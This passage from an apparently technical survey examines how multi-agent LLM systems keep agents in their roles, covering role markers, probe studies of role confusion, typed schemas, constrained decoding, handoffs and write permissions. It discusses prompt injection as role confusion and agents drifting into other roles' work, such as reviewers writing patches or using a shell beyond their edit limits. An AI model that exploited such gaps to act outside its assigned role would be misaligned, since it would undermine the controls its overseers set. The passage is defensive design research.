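The extra sentences might have mattered because of their meaning, so Wang and colleagues also tested two changes that added only distance. They either inserted empty tokens before the instruction or changed only its *position IDs*, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both cases, the model became less likely to treat the text as an instruction as the distance grew. It seemed to give special weight to whatever came first and treat everything after that alike, whether it came from the system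 or the user.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the role markers are too weak a signal. A marker appears only at the edges of a message, and models see few such markers in their initial training. Their remedy changes the position ID of every token in the user message. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token would normally be at k + 1. They move it to

k + 1 + d,

where d is a fixed gap, and number the rest of the user message from there. With d = 512, a user message that would have started at position 9 starts at 521. The order of the words within each message stays the same. They then fine-tune the model with the new numbers.

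When they trained on the first dataset, without swapped examples, the gap raised Llama's score from 33% to 62% on one test set, from 86% to 94% on another and from 33% to 37% on a third, but lowered it from 90% to 85% on the fourth. Gemma's score rose from 70% to 92% on one set and from 37% to 50% on another, and was already at least 99% on the other two. Training the markers themselves had little effect by comparison, changing none of Llama's scores by more than three points and none of Gemma's by more than five.

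On ordinary inputs, the gap only slightly reduced Llama's accuracy at checking passwords, from 98% after normal fine-tuning to 96% or 97%, depending on the gap. But with a score of 37% or 50%, the problem is far from solved. The method also separates only two roles, and Wang and colleagues did not test it with several speakers, although they list messages from other language models among the inputs that such systems must handle. Large commercial models get far more training on role markers, so they may not rely on the same shortcuts.

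### Reading roles from a model's internal state

Wang and colleagues used their models' replies to infer what the models had learned. Replies can be misleading, since a model might register a role correctly but not follow it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the model's internal state directly. The paper is about security, but its measurements apply to any text whose style doesn't match its label.

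They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take the numbers inside a model as input. For each model, they sampled 1,250 passages of web text and wrapped each passage in the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. (Many newer models write out their reasoning in a separate block before they answer.) The words were identical in all five versions, so a probe could learn to tell the roles apart only from the markers' effects on those numbers.

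For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought":

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ),

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the corresponding probabilities for the user and tool roles.

They first applied the probes to a two-turn conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its Userness was only 2%.

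The 85% is an average over the tokens of one short conversation, not the share of cases in which the model mistook user text for its own reasoning. Still, changing the markers barely affected the score, so something about the text itself must have produced it. Ye and colleagues attribute the score to style, including stock phrases such as "The user wants...".

A larger test used 200 real conversations on each of four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This time, the researchers put text written by users inside tool markers. Its average Userness was still between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%.

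The probability of the system role also fell steadily the further a token was from the start, and inserting system markers did not affect it. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with a different method and different models.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing. A footnote limits this claim to what linear projections can show, so another part of the internal state might still encode the marker. The probes also depended on markers leaving readable traces in web text, which has no strong role style of its own. The evidence therefore suggests that style can outweigh the marker when the two conflict, but it doesn't show that the marker has no effect. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

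A probe reading also does not by itself show what the model will do. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They measured how strongly instructions inside outside documents registered as system text. The score better separated instructions from ordinary content when the model went on to follow the instructions than when it didn't. The difference was clear on Qwen (0.82 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance) and small on Gemma (0.80 against 0.76).

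This is some evidence that perceived role and behaviour are connected, although Gupta and Tembey call their adaptation exploratory. They also cite work in which a probe's high score reflected the length, position or appearance of a text. Ye and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training on identical passages, but in their later tests the user and reasoning texts differed in more than style.

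### Labels in a team that shares one model

In many teams, every agent runs on the same model. The reviewer's comments then reach the engineer labeled as user messages but written in the style of the model's own replies, so label and style conflict in almost every message. If style outweighs the label here too, the engineer's model may represent the reviewer's comments partly as its own writing. In a group chat where four agents take turns and each receives every message, three of every four new messages the engineer sees come from other agents.

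This is an inference, since neither Wang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested teams of agents. It also uses "role" to mean both the speaker's place in the chat and an agent's job on the team. A probe can distinguish user text from assistant text, but it has no category for "reviewer" or "engineer". A model assigned to review code might mistake a colleague's comment for its own words and still stick to reviewing, or it might identify the speaker correctly and still write the patch itself. I expect labels to protect such a team less than they appear to, but how much less is unknown.

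The same findings give some reason to write names into the text. Ye and colleagues note that a plain statement of who is speaking can also shift the probe's reading, so "Reviewer said:" may influence the model more than the message's place in the user slot does. But any agent can write that phrase, as Cathy did, which is not true of a role token. The results on position suggest putting an agent's job description at the start of its system message, before any general background about the team. This is easy to try, although Wang and colleagues' evidence for it comes from small models that they fine-tuned themselves.

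Researchers could further test how style affects role drift by keeping the labels fixed, having another model rewrite the reviewer's messages in a different style, and counting how often the engineer starts to review code instead of writing it. If style matters as much as the probes suggest, the rewritten messages should cause less drift than the originals.

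## What does a typed message guarantee, and what does it leave free?

A role token only influences a model's output, but software can force a typed message to fit a schema. The schema may limit one field to two values and allow any text in another, so the amount of control varies by field.

### The envelope and the payload

A typed message usually names a sender, a receiver and a message type, and carries some content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical schema. The type must be one of eight words: inform, request, propose, accept, reject, query, confirm or failure. The sender, the receiver and the content can each be any string, and a "metadata" field can hold any named values the sender adds. A developer could easily restrict the sender to a list of the team's names, but nobody can write such a list for the content.

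The eight words come from an older tradition of labeling messages by *speech act*, the philosophers' term for what a person does by saying something, such as promising or ordering. Designers of agent languages began doing this in the 1990s. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) had labels such as "tell" and "ask-one", and the later standard FIPA-ACL had "inform" and "request". Both kept the label separate from the content, which could be in any language the agents shared.

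FIPA-ACL also defined its labels by the sender's beliefs and intentions, so an agent should "inform" others only of what it believes. An observer can't tell from the message whether the agent believes it, and the label doesn't show whose job the content belongs to. The reviewer in the login example could defensibly label its replacement patch an "inform", a "propose" or a "reject".

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 to connect agents from different companies, has no such list of acts. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", and one or more parts that hold text, files or structured data. Two agents that exchange structured data still need to agree on its fields.

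Zhou and Peng (2026), in *Structured Data Schema Interaction Protocol for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose a way to reach that agreement. Their document is a draft for the internet's main standards body. An agent that offers a service publishes a list of keys, each with a type and a description, and the agent that wants the service fills them in. Every list includes an optional key named "other" for anything that fits no other key, and the service must accept messages that use it.

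In the draft's own example, a user asks a photo-editing service for several changes, including bigger eyes. The resulting message sets the true-or-false key `eye_enlargement` to false, but its free-text field "other" contains "increase eye size proportionally". Zhou and Peng explain that the schema has no key for the amount of enlargement. The message is valid even though the two fields contradict each other, so the receiving agent has to choose between them.

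*MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams whose members each see only part of their surroundings, gives the model much less freedom. When its message protocol is on, software writes a line with the sender's identity, position, goal and intended action. Another line reports an observation drawn from the available evidence. The model then adds one short sentence with a plan, a request or a comment, and software rejects messages with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. This is about as small as a free-text field can be, but the model can still use it to give a teammate an order.

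### How a decoder enforces a schema

Constrained decoding rules out invalid tokens while the model writes, so software first has to translate the schema into rules that apply one token at a time. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, describes how the tool Outlines does this. It turns the schema into a text pattern and then into a finite-state machine, a map of every position the output can be in and the tokens that may follow. A rival tool, XGrammar, compiles a grammar instead. Generation then repeats four steps:

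1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software looks up which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token from what remains, adds it to the text and moves to the next position on the map.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the middle steps as a formula. If P(s) is the model's probability for token s, given the prompt and everything written so far, the constrained probability is

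P_C(s) = P(s) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other,

where Z is the sum of P over all permitted tokens.

Suppose the login reviewer is about to fill in the verdict field, and each possible value is one token. The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6, "changes_requested" 0.3 and "reject" 0.1. The schema doesn't permit "reject", so Z, the sum of the permitted values' probabilities, is 0.9. Dividing by Z raises "approve" to about 0.67 and "changes_requested" to about 0.33.

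Because the decoder looks only one token ahead, it can distort the result. For example, the model may give "approve" a high probability because it usually continues with "once the tests pass", and would stop after "approve" only one time in ten. The schema allows only a closing quotation mark after "approve", so the team gets an unconditional approval two times in three, although the model would have written one only 6% of the time without the schema.

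*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that some researchers try to correct this by sampling complete valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities. In the example, a plain approval has probability 0.06 and requested changes have 0.3, so such a method would approve about one time in six. Exact sampling of this kind takes too much computation in practice, so these methods approximate it.

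Nearly every token is legal in the comments field, so Z stays close to 1 and the model writes much the same text as it would without the constraint. The decoder only has to make sure that quotation marks and line breaks inside the string are correctly formatted and that the string eventually ends. A description of a bug and a complete replacement for limit.py both satisfy those rules.

### A role field with one permitted value

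Suppose the reviewer's schema begins with a "role" field whose only permitted value is "reviewer". When the model reaches this field, only one continuation is legal. If the model gave it a probability of p, then Z is also p, and the constrained probability is p / p = 1, whether p was 0.99 or 0.0001.

The field is therefore always correct, so it can't be used to judge the agent's behaviour. In Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026), for example, the schema for calendar appointments has a field for the tool's name with only one permitted value. His scoring program first tests whether the name is right, but under constrained decoding that test can't fail. Likewise, a log in which every message has the correct role is evidence that the decoder works, but not that the agents stayed in their roles.

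The discarded number p would be more informative. A harness with access to the model's probabilities could record p before applying the mask. A low value would mean the model had been about to write something else, which might be another role or only a different spelling of the same one.

Forced words can still influence the text that follows, because the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, including the forced ones. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step". Accuracy generally rose on both school-level and competition mathematics, but one model, Qwen3.5-4B, lost 6.6% on the competition problems. A forced role might similarly remind an agent of its job, and researchers have tried to reduce echoing with a two-field schema based partly on this idea.

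### Why the order of fields matters

A role field that reminds an agent of its role can affect only the text after it, because a language model writes from left to right and can't go back to revise earlier fields. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields in an object, so a validator will accept a role field at the end of a message. A field placed there can't influence the message it labels, but it can influence the agent's later messages because it is part of their history.

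A valid message can also give a reason that played no part in the decision. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to take the last letter of each word in a list and join them together. They asked for a "reason" field and an "answer" field, and used a mode that guaranteed valid JSON but no particular schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply, so the reason could only justify an answer the model had already given.

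The review schema in the login example has this flaw too, because "verdict" comes before "comments". A reviewer might choose "approve" and then discover, while writing its comments, that the counter never resets. Swapping the two fields would let it examine the code before it decides.

Some message formats leave no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares several ways of getting structured answers to hard math problems from GPT-4o mini, an older model. When the model had to answer through a function call, it wrote only the call's arguments, without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell to 10%. In plain JSON mode, accuracy fell by nine points, which was not statistically significant. This matters for agent teams because frameworks often deliver messages between agents as function calls.

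### Valid messages with wrong contents

Chavan measured separately whether outputs fitted their schemas and whether their contents were right. He gave five small models 14 tasks, such as extracting details from a receipt or calling functions, and ran them without constraints and with each of two tools that constrain output, Outlines and XGrammar. Both tools raised the share of outputs that fitted their schemas to 100% for every model. Content accuracy improved too, but most of the models still made errors in content.

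| Model | Valid outputs, unconstrained | Content accuracy, unconstrained | Content accuracy, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With only 14 tasks, 92.9% means one invalid output and 78.6% means three, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The whole improvement in validity comes from eight outputs out of 70. Some of these had type errors, such as a price written as text instead of a number, and in those cases the constraint corrected the content as well as the form.

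The remaining errors included two on a task that required the model to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B, constrained by XGrammar, made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because both the schema and the scoring rule required only that the body be a string.

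Enforcing a schema can also coincide with less accurate contents. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, to turn 200 requests into calendar appointments. When the prompt only asked for JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% of the appointments were right. When the decoder enforced the schema, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% of the appointments were right. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid 180-minute appointment.

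All 104 failures under the enforced schema included a wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. A general loss of ability would probably have caused errors in other fields too, so this looks like a specific fault in how the model and decoder handled the duration. Ray repeated some of his experiments with a second decoding engine, but he did not repeat this experiment.

His larger test, with three small models and five kinds of puzzle, had a less dramatic result. Enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the right answers given without the schema were in malformed JSON that a program couldn't use, so the share of answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the constraint.

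Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. This shift in the kind of error matters to a team of agents because a program can detect a malformed message and ask for another, but it will pass a well-formed wrong one to the next agent.

Larger models also have this problem when the schemas are hard. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading models of late 2025 to return the contents of 35 PDF documents as JSON. On tables of sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed the check on content. That figure is low partly because the scoring was strict and could fail a whole list of athletes over its arrangement, even when most of the individual values were right.

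Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the test with each provider's own structured-output mode. This mode guarantees valid output only for schemas the provider supports, and the provider rejects other schemas before the model writes anything. As a result, the share of valid outputs across all documents fell from 51% to 37%. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs in the first test, and that accounts for most of the net loss of 30.

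The contents improved in some cases and got worse in others. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Every model failed on the largest schema, which had 369 fields, in both modes. Messages between agents usually have far fewer fields than these schemas, so a four-field review is unlikely to run into such limits.

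### Does a required format make models reason worse?

If strict formats made agents worse at their jobs, designers would have to choose between controlling messages and getting good work. Tam and colleagues started much of this debate in 2024. They found that models often did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format, and that stricter rules generally hurt more. But restricting the possible answers sometimes helped with classification, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Flash in medical diagnosis.

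Some of the effects they measured were large but varied widely with the prompt's wording. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in plain text and 87.0% when the prompt simply asked for JSON. When the prompt also specified the fields, its average fell to 23.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points across different wordings. GPT-4o mini lost only about three points on the same problems under a newer mode that enforced a full schema, and it gained three on the last-letter task.

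According to Nguyen and colleagues, a published reply from the company dottxt later that year blamed unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained settings. Their own paper supports a version of that objection with a proof. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a permitted answer Y of T tokens, constrained decoding therefore gives

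P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Every Z is at most 1, so the division can't lower the probability of Y. Constrained decoding therefore can't make the correct answer less likely if that answer is permitted.

The proof assumes that the prompt, the format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and it counts a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it. Under these conditions it holds, but it covers only the correct answer. In the invented review, where the reviewer should request changes, the probability of "changes_requested" rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. But wrong approvals rose from 6% to 67%, because the decoder turned unusable verdicts into valid ones. Ray found the same kind of shift in his puzzles.

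The proof also makes Ray's calendar result harder to explain. If every unconstrained reply is already valid, a decoder that removes only invalid tokens should change almost nothing. Something else must have differed between the two modes. The grammar may have been stricter than the validator, for example by requiring one field order or spacing where the validator accepts several. Ray attributes the loss to the limited capacity of small models, but he doesn't test for such differences.

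Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect already appeared when the format was only requested. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the answers.

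*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. In its tests on 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them. Enforcing a grammar lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and found that just asking for a format lowered its score by 6.6 points on average. Their problems were harder, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different prompts and scoring. The effect of enforcing a grammar varied so much between models that a result from one is weak evidence about the others.

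The studies agree more on a remedy, which is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Letting the model think in a separate block first also recovered most of the loss on reasoning tasks, but it did not close the gap on writing tasks and sometimes widened it. In Ray's smaller test of several message formats, models scored 26.8% when the schema had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a field for reasons, and 40.7% when they reasoned freely first.

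Newer commercial models may need the remedy less. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked them for a format, and sometimes improved. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, another text format with labelled parts, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points. The model often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the answer. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output covered only JSON.

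A designer can therefore probably use typed messages with current models with little loss in performance, provided the agents can think first. But that thinking happens outside the schema, and its conclusions can shape the message the agent passes on.

### Passing a message along a chain

A format also has to preserve information when agents rewrite and pass on each other's messages. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested this with briefs that each contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and which port a server used. Agents rewrote the brief in turn, each seeing only the previous version. After each of six rewrites, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program calculated recall, the share of answers that matched the original facts.

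Zeng compared five formats. Two were ordinary prose, one with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. The others were JSON with six fixed keys, lists of three-part statements (subject, relation, object), and lines that each had a name and a value.

With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the format hardly mattered. Recall after six hops was at least 0.973 in every format. Careful prose reached 1.000 with 143 tokens per message, compared with 0.998 and 194 tokens for JSON. Zeng also asked each agent to explain which item was most urgent before it rewrote the brief. Their messages grew by 24% to 53%, but any effect on recall was smaller than two points.

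The results were very different with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model that had trouble with Ray's appointments. Here are both models on the same 50 briefs:

| Format | Strong model: recall after six hops | Small model: points lost between hop 1 and hop 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 0.998 | 21.8 |
| Careful prose | 1.000 | 14.5 |
| JSON with fixed keys | 0.997 | 4.7 |
| Three-part statements | 0.985 | 20.7 |
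| Name and value lines | 0.977 | 14.2 |

With the small model, JSON lost the least after the first hop, but its recall at that hop was only 0.800, compared with 0.962 for careful prose, because converting the brief into fixed keys was itself difficult. Careful prose was still ahead after six hops, at 0.817, while three-part statements came last at 0.612. The differences between formats were 8.7 times as large as with the strong model, or 2.2 times by a cruder measure based only on matching the original wording. The two models differ in much more than size, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The small model's JSON was invalid only 1% of the time, so the model lost facts even though it almost always kept to the format.

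In chains run by the small model, Zeng then replaced a task owner's name after the third hop with a name that appeared nowhere else in the brief. This was possible in 164 of 200 chains, because the right name had already disappeared from the others. The wrong name was still present after the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, while the right name survived in 86% to 100% of unaltered copies. The replacement did not detectably damage the other eleven facts in any format.

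The fixed keys evidently help a weak model preserve information, whether true or false. Zeng didn't plant errors in the strong model's chains. The experiment tested correction less well, because nothing in a brief contradicted the planted name and no agent could have known it was wrong. The agents also couldn't drift from their roles, since they all had the same job of copying the brief. Still, agents that pass on a wrong name so reliably would probably also pass on a patch in a comments field if they were told to keep everything.

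## How do handoff rules and write permissions limit what an agent can do?

A schema controls the form of a message. The harness can also control when an agent runs, where it can pass its work and what it can change. Designers mainly do this in four ways, from loosest to strictest: a selector picks the next speaker, an agent hands off work through a tool call, a workflow advances only after a check passes, or each role can change only its own part of the shared data.

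### Choosing the next speaker

A *speaker selector* picks the agent that the harness calls next. It can be a fixed rule, like CAMEL's turn-taking, or another model that reads the conversation and chooses an agent. In the login team, a fixed rule could guarantee that the reviewer never runs before the engineer has submitted code, while a model would usually get the order right but could call the reviewer too early.

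In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a team of the second sort as a baseline for their own system. The team plays a text-based household game and uses LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows as graphs. A supervisor agent coordinates a planner that writes or revises the plan, an action agent that picks a move, and a critic that checks it. The supervisor then finalises the turn, so in principle it could overrule the other three.

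Selectors prevent agents from acting out of turn, but they don't limit what an agent writes during its turn, as role flipping in CAMEL showed.

### Handoffs as tool calls

With a handoff tool, the current agent decides which agent goes next. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building library, uses the example of a customer-support team. The model sees each destination as a tool, so the first agent passes a customer to the refund agent by calling `transfer_to_refund_agent`. It can choose only among the destinations that the developer has registered.

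The call can also carry a small typed payload, such as the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high". The developer's code can log these values before the refund agent takes over, but they don't change which agent takes over. The refund agent still receives the entire conversation, including everything the first agent wrote, unless the developer adds a filter.

How strictly the library checks the payload depends on how the developer writes the schema. With Zod, a validation library for TypeScript, the software checks the values before the developer's code runs. A raw JSON schema only describes what the model should send.

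None of this forces an agent to hand off. The first agent could answer the refund question without calling the tool. Its choice still depends partly on the prompt's wording, and OpenAI supplies a standard opening for agents' prompts because models respond more reliably when the prompt mentions handoffs. Developers can control handoffs more firmly by hiding one until a condition is met. For example, they could keep the engineer from passing code to the reviewer until the tests have run.

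A handoff also differs from delegation. According to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, a handoff lets the new agent continue the conversation directly with the user, while Docker's `transfer_task` tool delegates one piece of work and collects the result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends delegation, with specialists as tools, when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. The main agent can then rewrite or ignore what the specialist said, which it can't do after a handoff because the specialist's answer goes straight to the user.

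### Workflows with a check between steps

A *state machine* is a set of stages that a task can be in, together with rules for moving between them. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, use one to run software teams. Their system, SEMAP, runs on top of the Agent2Agent protocol and gives each role a *behavioural contract*:

C = (name, I, O),

where I is the set of items the role needs before it can start and O is the set it must deliver. A reviewer might need code and have to deliver a review log. Messages have the form

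M = (sender, receiver, payload),

and the payload is a list of labelled objects, such as code or a reviewer's comment. The state machine that governs the whole task is

L = (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F).

S is the set of stages, such as "implementing" and "reviewing", and Σ is the set of possible check results, such as "pass" and "fail". The task begins in stage s₀ and ends in a stage in F. The function δ takes the current stage and the result of the check and returns the next stage.

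For the login team, a designer could set δ(reviewing, fail) = implementing and δ(reviewing, pass) = completed. The engineer then can't finish the job just by saying it is done. The check is fairly reliable if the result comes from a test run, but if it comes from the reviewer's model, a careless approval can still advance the workflow.

SEMAP's contracts list what a role must receive and deliver, but they provide no way to state the prohibitions that Yang and colleagues consider essential. So a reviewer that includes a complete patch in its review log still fulfills its contract.

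Mao and colleagues compared SEMAP with a team built in MetaGPT. On programming tasks, the MetaGPT team had a CEO, a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester. Both systems could use up to five rounds. On security tasks, an auditor, a critic and a tester analysed each piece of code once and voted on whether it was vulnerable. GPT-4o then sorted the failures into unclear specifications, misalignment between agents and poor verification.

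| Task | Model | Failures, baseline | Failures, SEMAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions (HumanEval) | GPT-4.1 nano | 256 | 92 | 64.1% |
| Short functions (HumanEval) | DeepSeek-V3 | 112 | 34 | 69.6% |
| Whole programs (ProgramDev) | GPT-4.1 nano | 103 | 90 | 12.6% |
| Whole programs (ProgramDev) | DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 29 | 56.7% |
| Vulnerabilities in C and C++ | GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 56 | 28.2% |
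| Vulnerabilities in C and C++ | DeepSeek-V3 | 48 | 44 | 8.3% |
| Vulnerabilities in Python | GPT-4.1 nano | 38 | 20 | 47.4% |
| Vulnerabilities in Python | DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 46 | 16.4% |

Failures fell in every row, but it is hard to say why. SEMAP adds contracts, typed messages and the state machine together, and Mao and colleagues leave testing each part separately to future work. A model also counted the failures, and it may find fewer misunderstandings in an orderly record than in a messy one. The same failure can count in more than one category.

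The misalignment category is the closest to role drift, and its results are mixed. On whole programs, DeepSeek-V3's count fell from 8 to 0, while GPT-4.1 nano's stayed at 9. Mao and colleagues don't separately count agents that did another role's work, so we can't tell from the table whether SEMAP's agents kept to their roles any better.

### Shared data with separate owners

PatchBoard, the system that Zhang and colleagues compared with their LangGraph team, replaces conversation with edits to a shared record. Each worker reads part of the record and proposes a change in JSON Patch, a standard format for describing edits to a JSON document. Each operation in a patch specifies the exact place it would change. Workers can add objects, replace values and test whether a value has changed since they read it, but by default they can't delete anything.

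Before the work starts, an agent called the Architect reads the user's request and writes a blueprint that lays out the shared record, the workers, what each worker may read and write, and which changes should activate which worker. From then on, an ordinary program called the *kernel* runs the team. For example, it might let an evidence collector add items under `/evidence/-` but reject its changes to `/claims/*/status`, which belongs to the verifier.

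The kernel first applies a proposed patch to a temporary copy of the record. Let Δ be the patch, W the worker's write contract, S the current record and S′ the copy after the patch. The kernel accepts the patch if

Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, W) ∧ (S′ ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid(S′) ∧ Inv(S, Δ, S′).

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all five conditions must hold. The patch must be well formed and touch only places that the worker's contract permits. The kernel must be able to apply it (⊥ stands for a failed attempt). The resulting record must fit the schema, and the change must respect any further rules in the blueprint. If any condition fails, the kernel leaves the real record unchanged and logs the patch with the reason for its rejection.

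The guarantee depends on the blueprint, which a language model wrote. The kernel checks the blueprint's form, but it can't check whether the Architect divided the work sensibly. If the Architect gives the reviewer write access to the code, the kernel will enforce that permission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an overly permissive schema weakens the separation of roles.

PatchBoard was tested on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. It was compared with the LangGraph team and with Flock, a framework whose agents exchange typed documents through a shared workspace. Each system attempted 126 tasks five times, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and all ran on Qwen-plus.

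| System | Attempts that succeeded | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 of 630 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

Tokens per success is the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. Multiplying it by the success rate gives about 38,500 tokens per attempt for PatchBoard, 39,500 for Flock and 113,000 for the LangGraph team. PatchBoard and Flock therefore used nearly the same number of tokens per attempt, and PatchBoard's advantage over Flock comes from solving more tasks. The LangGraph team used far more tokens per attempt and also had a low success rate.

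Write permissions are only one possible reason for PatchBoard's lead. Its team also had a verifier, while the Flock team had only a planner and an executor. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of a shared workspace without the kernel's checks, one plain and one with structured JSON, and both solved fewer tasks than PatchBoard. Removing the patch interface or the limits on what each worker reads lowered success more than removing any other part they tested. The smallest reading limit they tried, 1,000 characters, worked best. So part of the benefit seems to come from showing each worker less.

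Another experiment tested the permissions more directly. Zhang and colleagues planted 200 faults of each type in each system and recorded how often the bad content got through:

| Planted fault | Plain workspace | Structured JSON workspace | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

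The structured workspace stopped most malformed updates but still let through about half of the unauthorised writes. A well-formed update can come from the wrong agent, so ownership needs its own check. PatchBoard's rate of zero is what a correctly written kernel should produce. Its 43% rate for false claims shows the limit of such checks, which can't verify whether a well-formed claim is true.

Because the faults were planted, the experiment doesn't show how often agents try to do each other's work. PatchBoard logs every rejected patch, so counting the unauthorised writes that workers attempted on their own would be an easy way to measure one kind of role drift, but Zhang and colleagues report only the planted ones.

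### Sub-agents in coding tools

Commercial coding tools use a simpler arrangement. A main agent gives a task to a *sub-agent*, which has its own instructions and often fewer tools. The sub-agent then returns a written result. In March 2026, Willison (2026) listed documentation for this feature in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and several other tools.

He also quoted an example prompt from the Codex documentation in which one sub-agent reproduces a bug, another traces the responsible code and a third makes the smallest fix "once the failure mode is clear". This is a small standard operating procedure, but it exists only in the prompt, so the main agent could still start the third sub-agent early.

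Software enforces other limits. OpenAI gives the example of `pr_explorer`, a Codex sub-agent that gathers evidence before anyone proposes changes to the code. Its settings include a read-only *sandbox*, which blocks changes to files, and its instructions tell it to stay in exploration mode and avoid proposing fixes. The sandbox can stop the explorer from applying a fix, but only the instructions discourage it from writing one in its report. OpenAI also advises developers to write instructions that keep an agent from "drifting into adjacent work", which suggests that its staff don't expect the sandbox to prevent this.

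Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent can search and read code, but Anthropic doesn't let it use the Write and Edit tools. Anthropic also describes a documentation reviewer that might have only Read and Grep, a text-search tool, so it couldn't accidentally modify the files.

Withholding an edit tool limits an agent less if it still has a shell. In Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, an example code reviewer has no Edit or Write tool but does have Bash, which can run commands that change files. Unless a sandbox or another permission rule blocks those commands, only the reviewer's prompt, which assigns it a different job, keeps it from changing the code.

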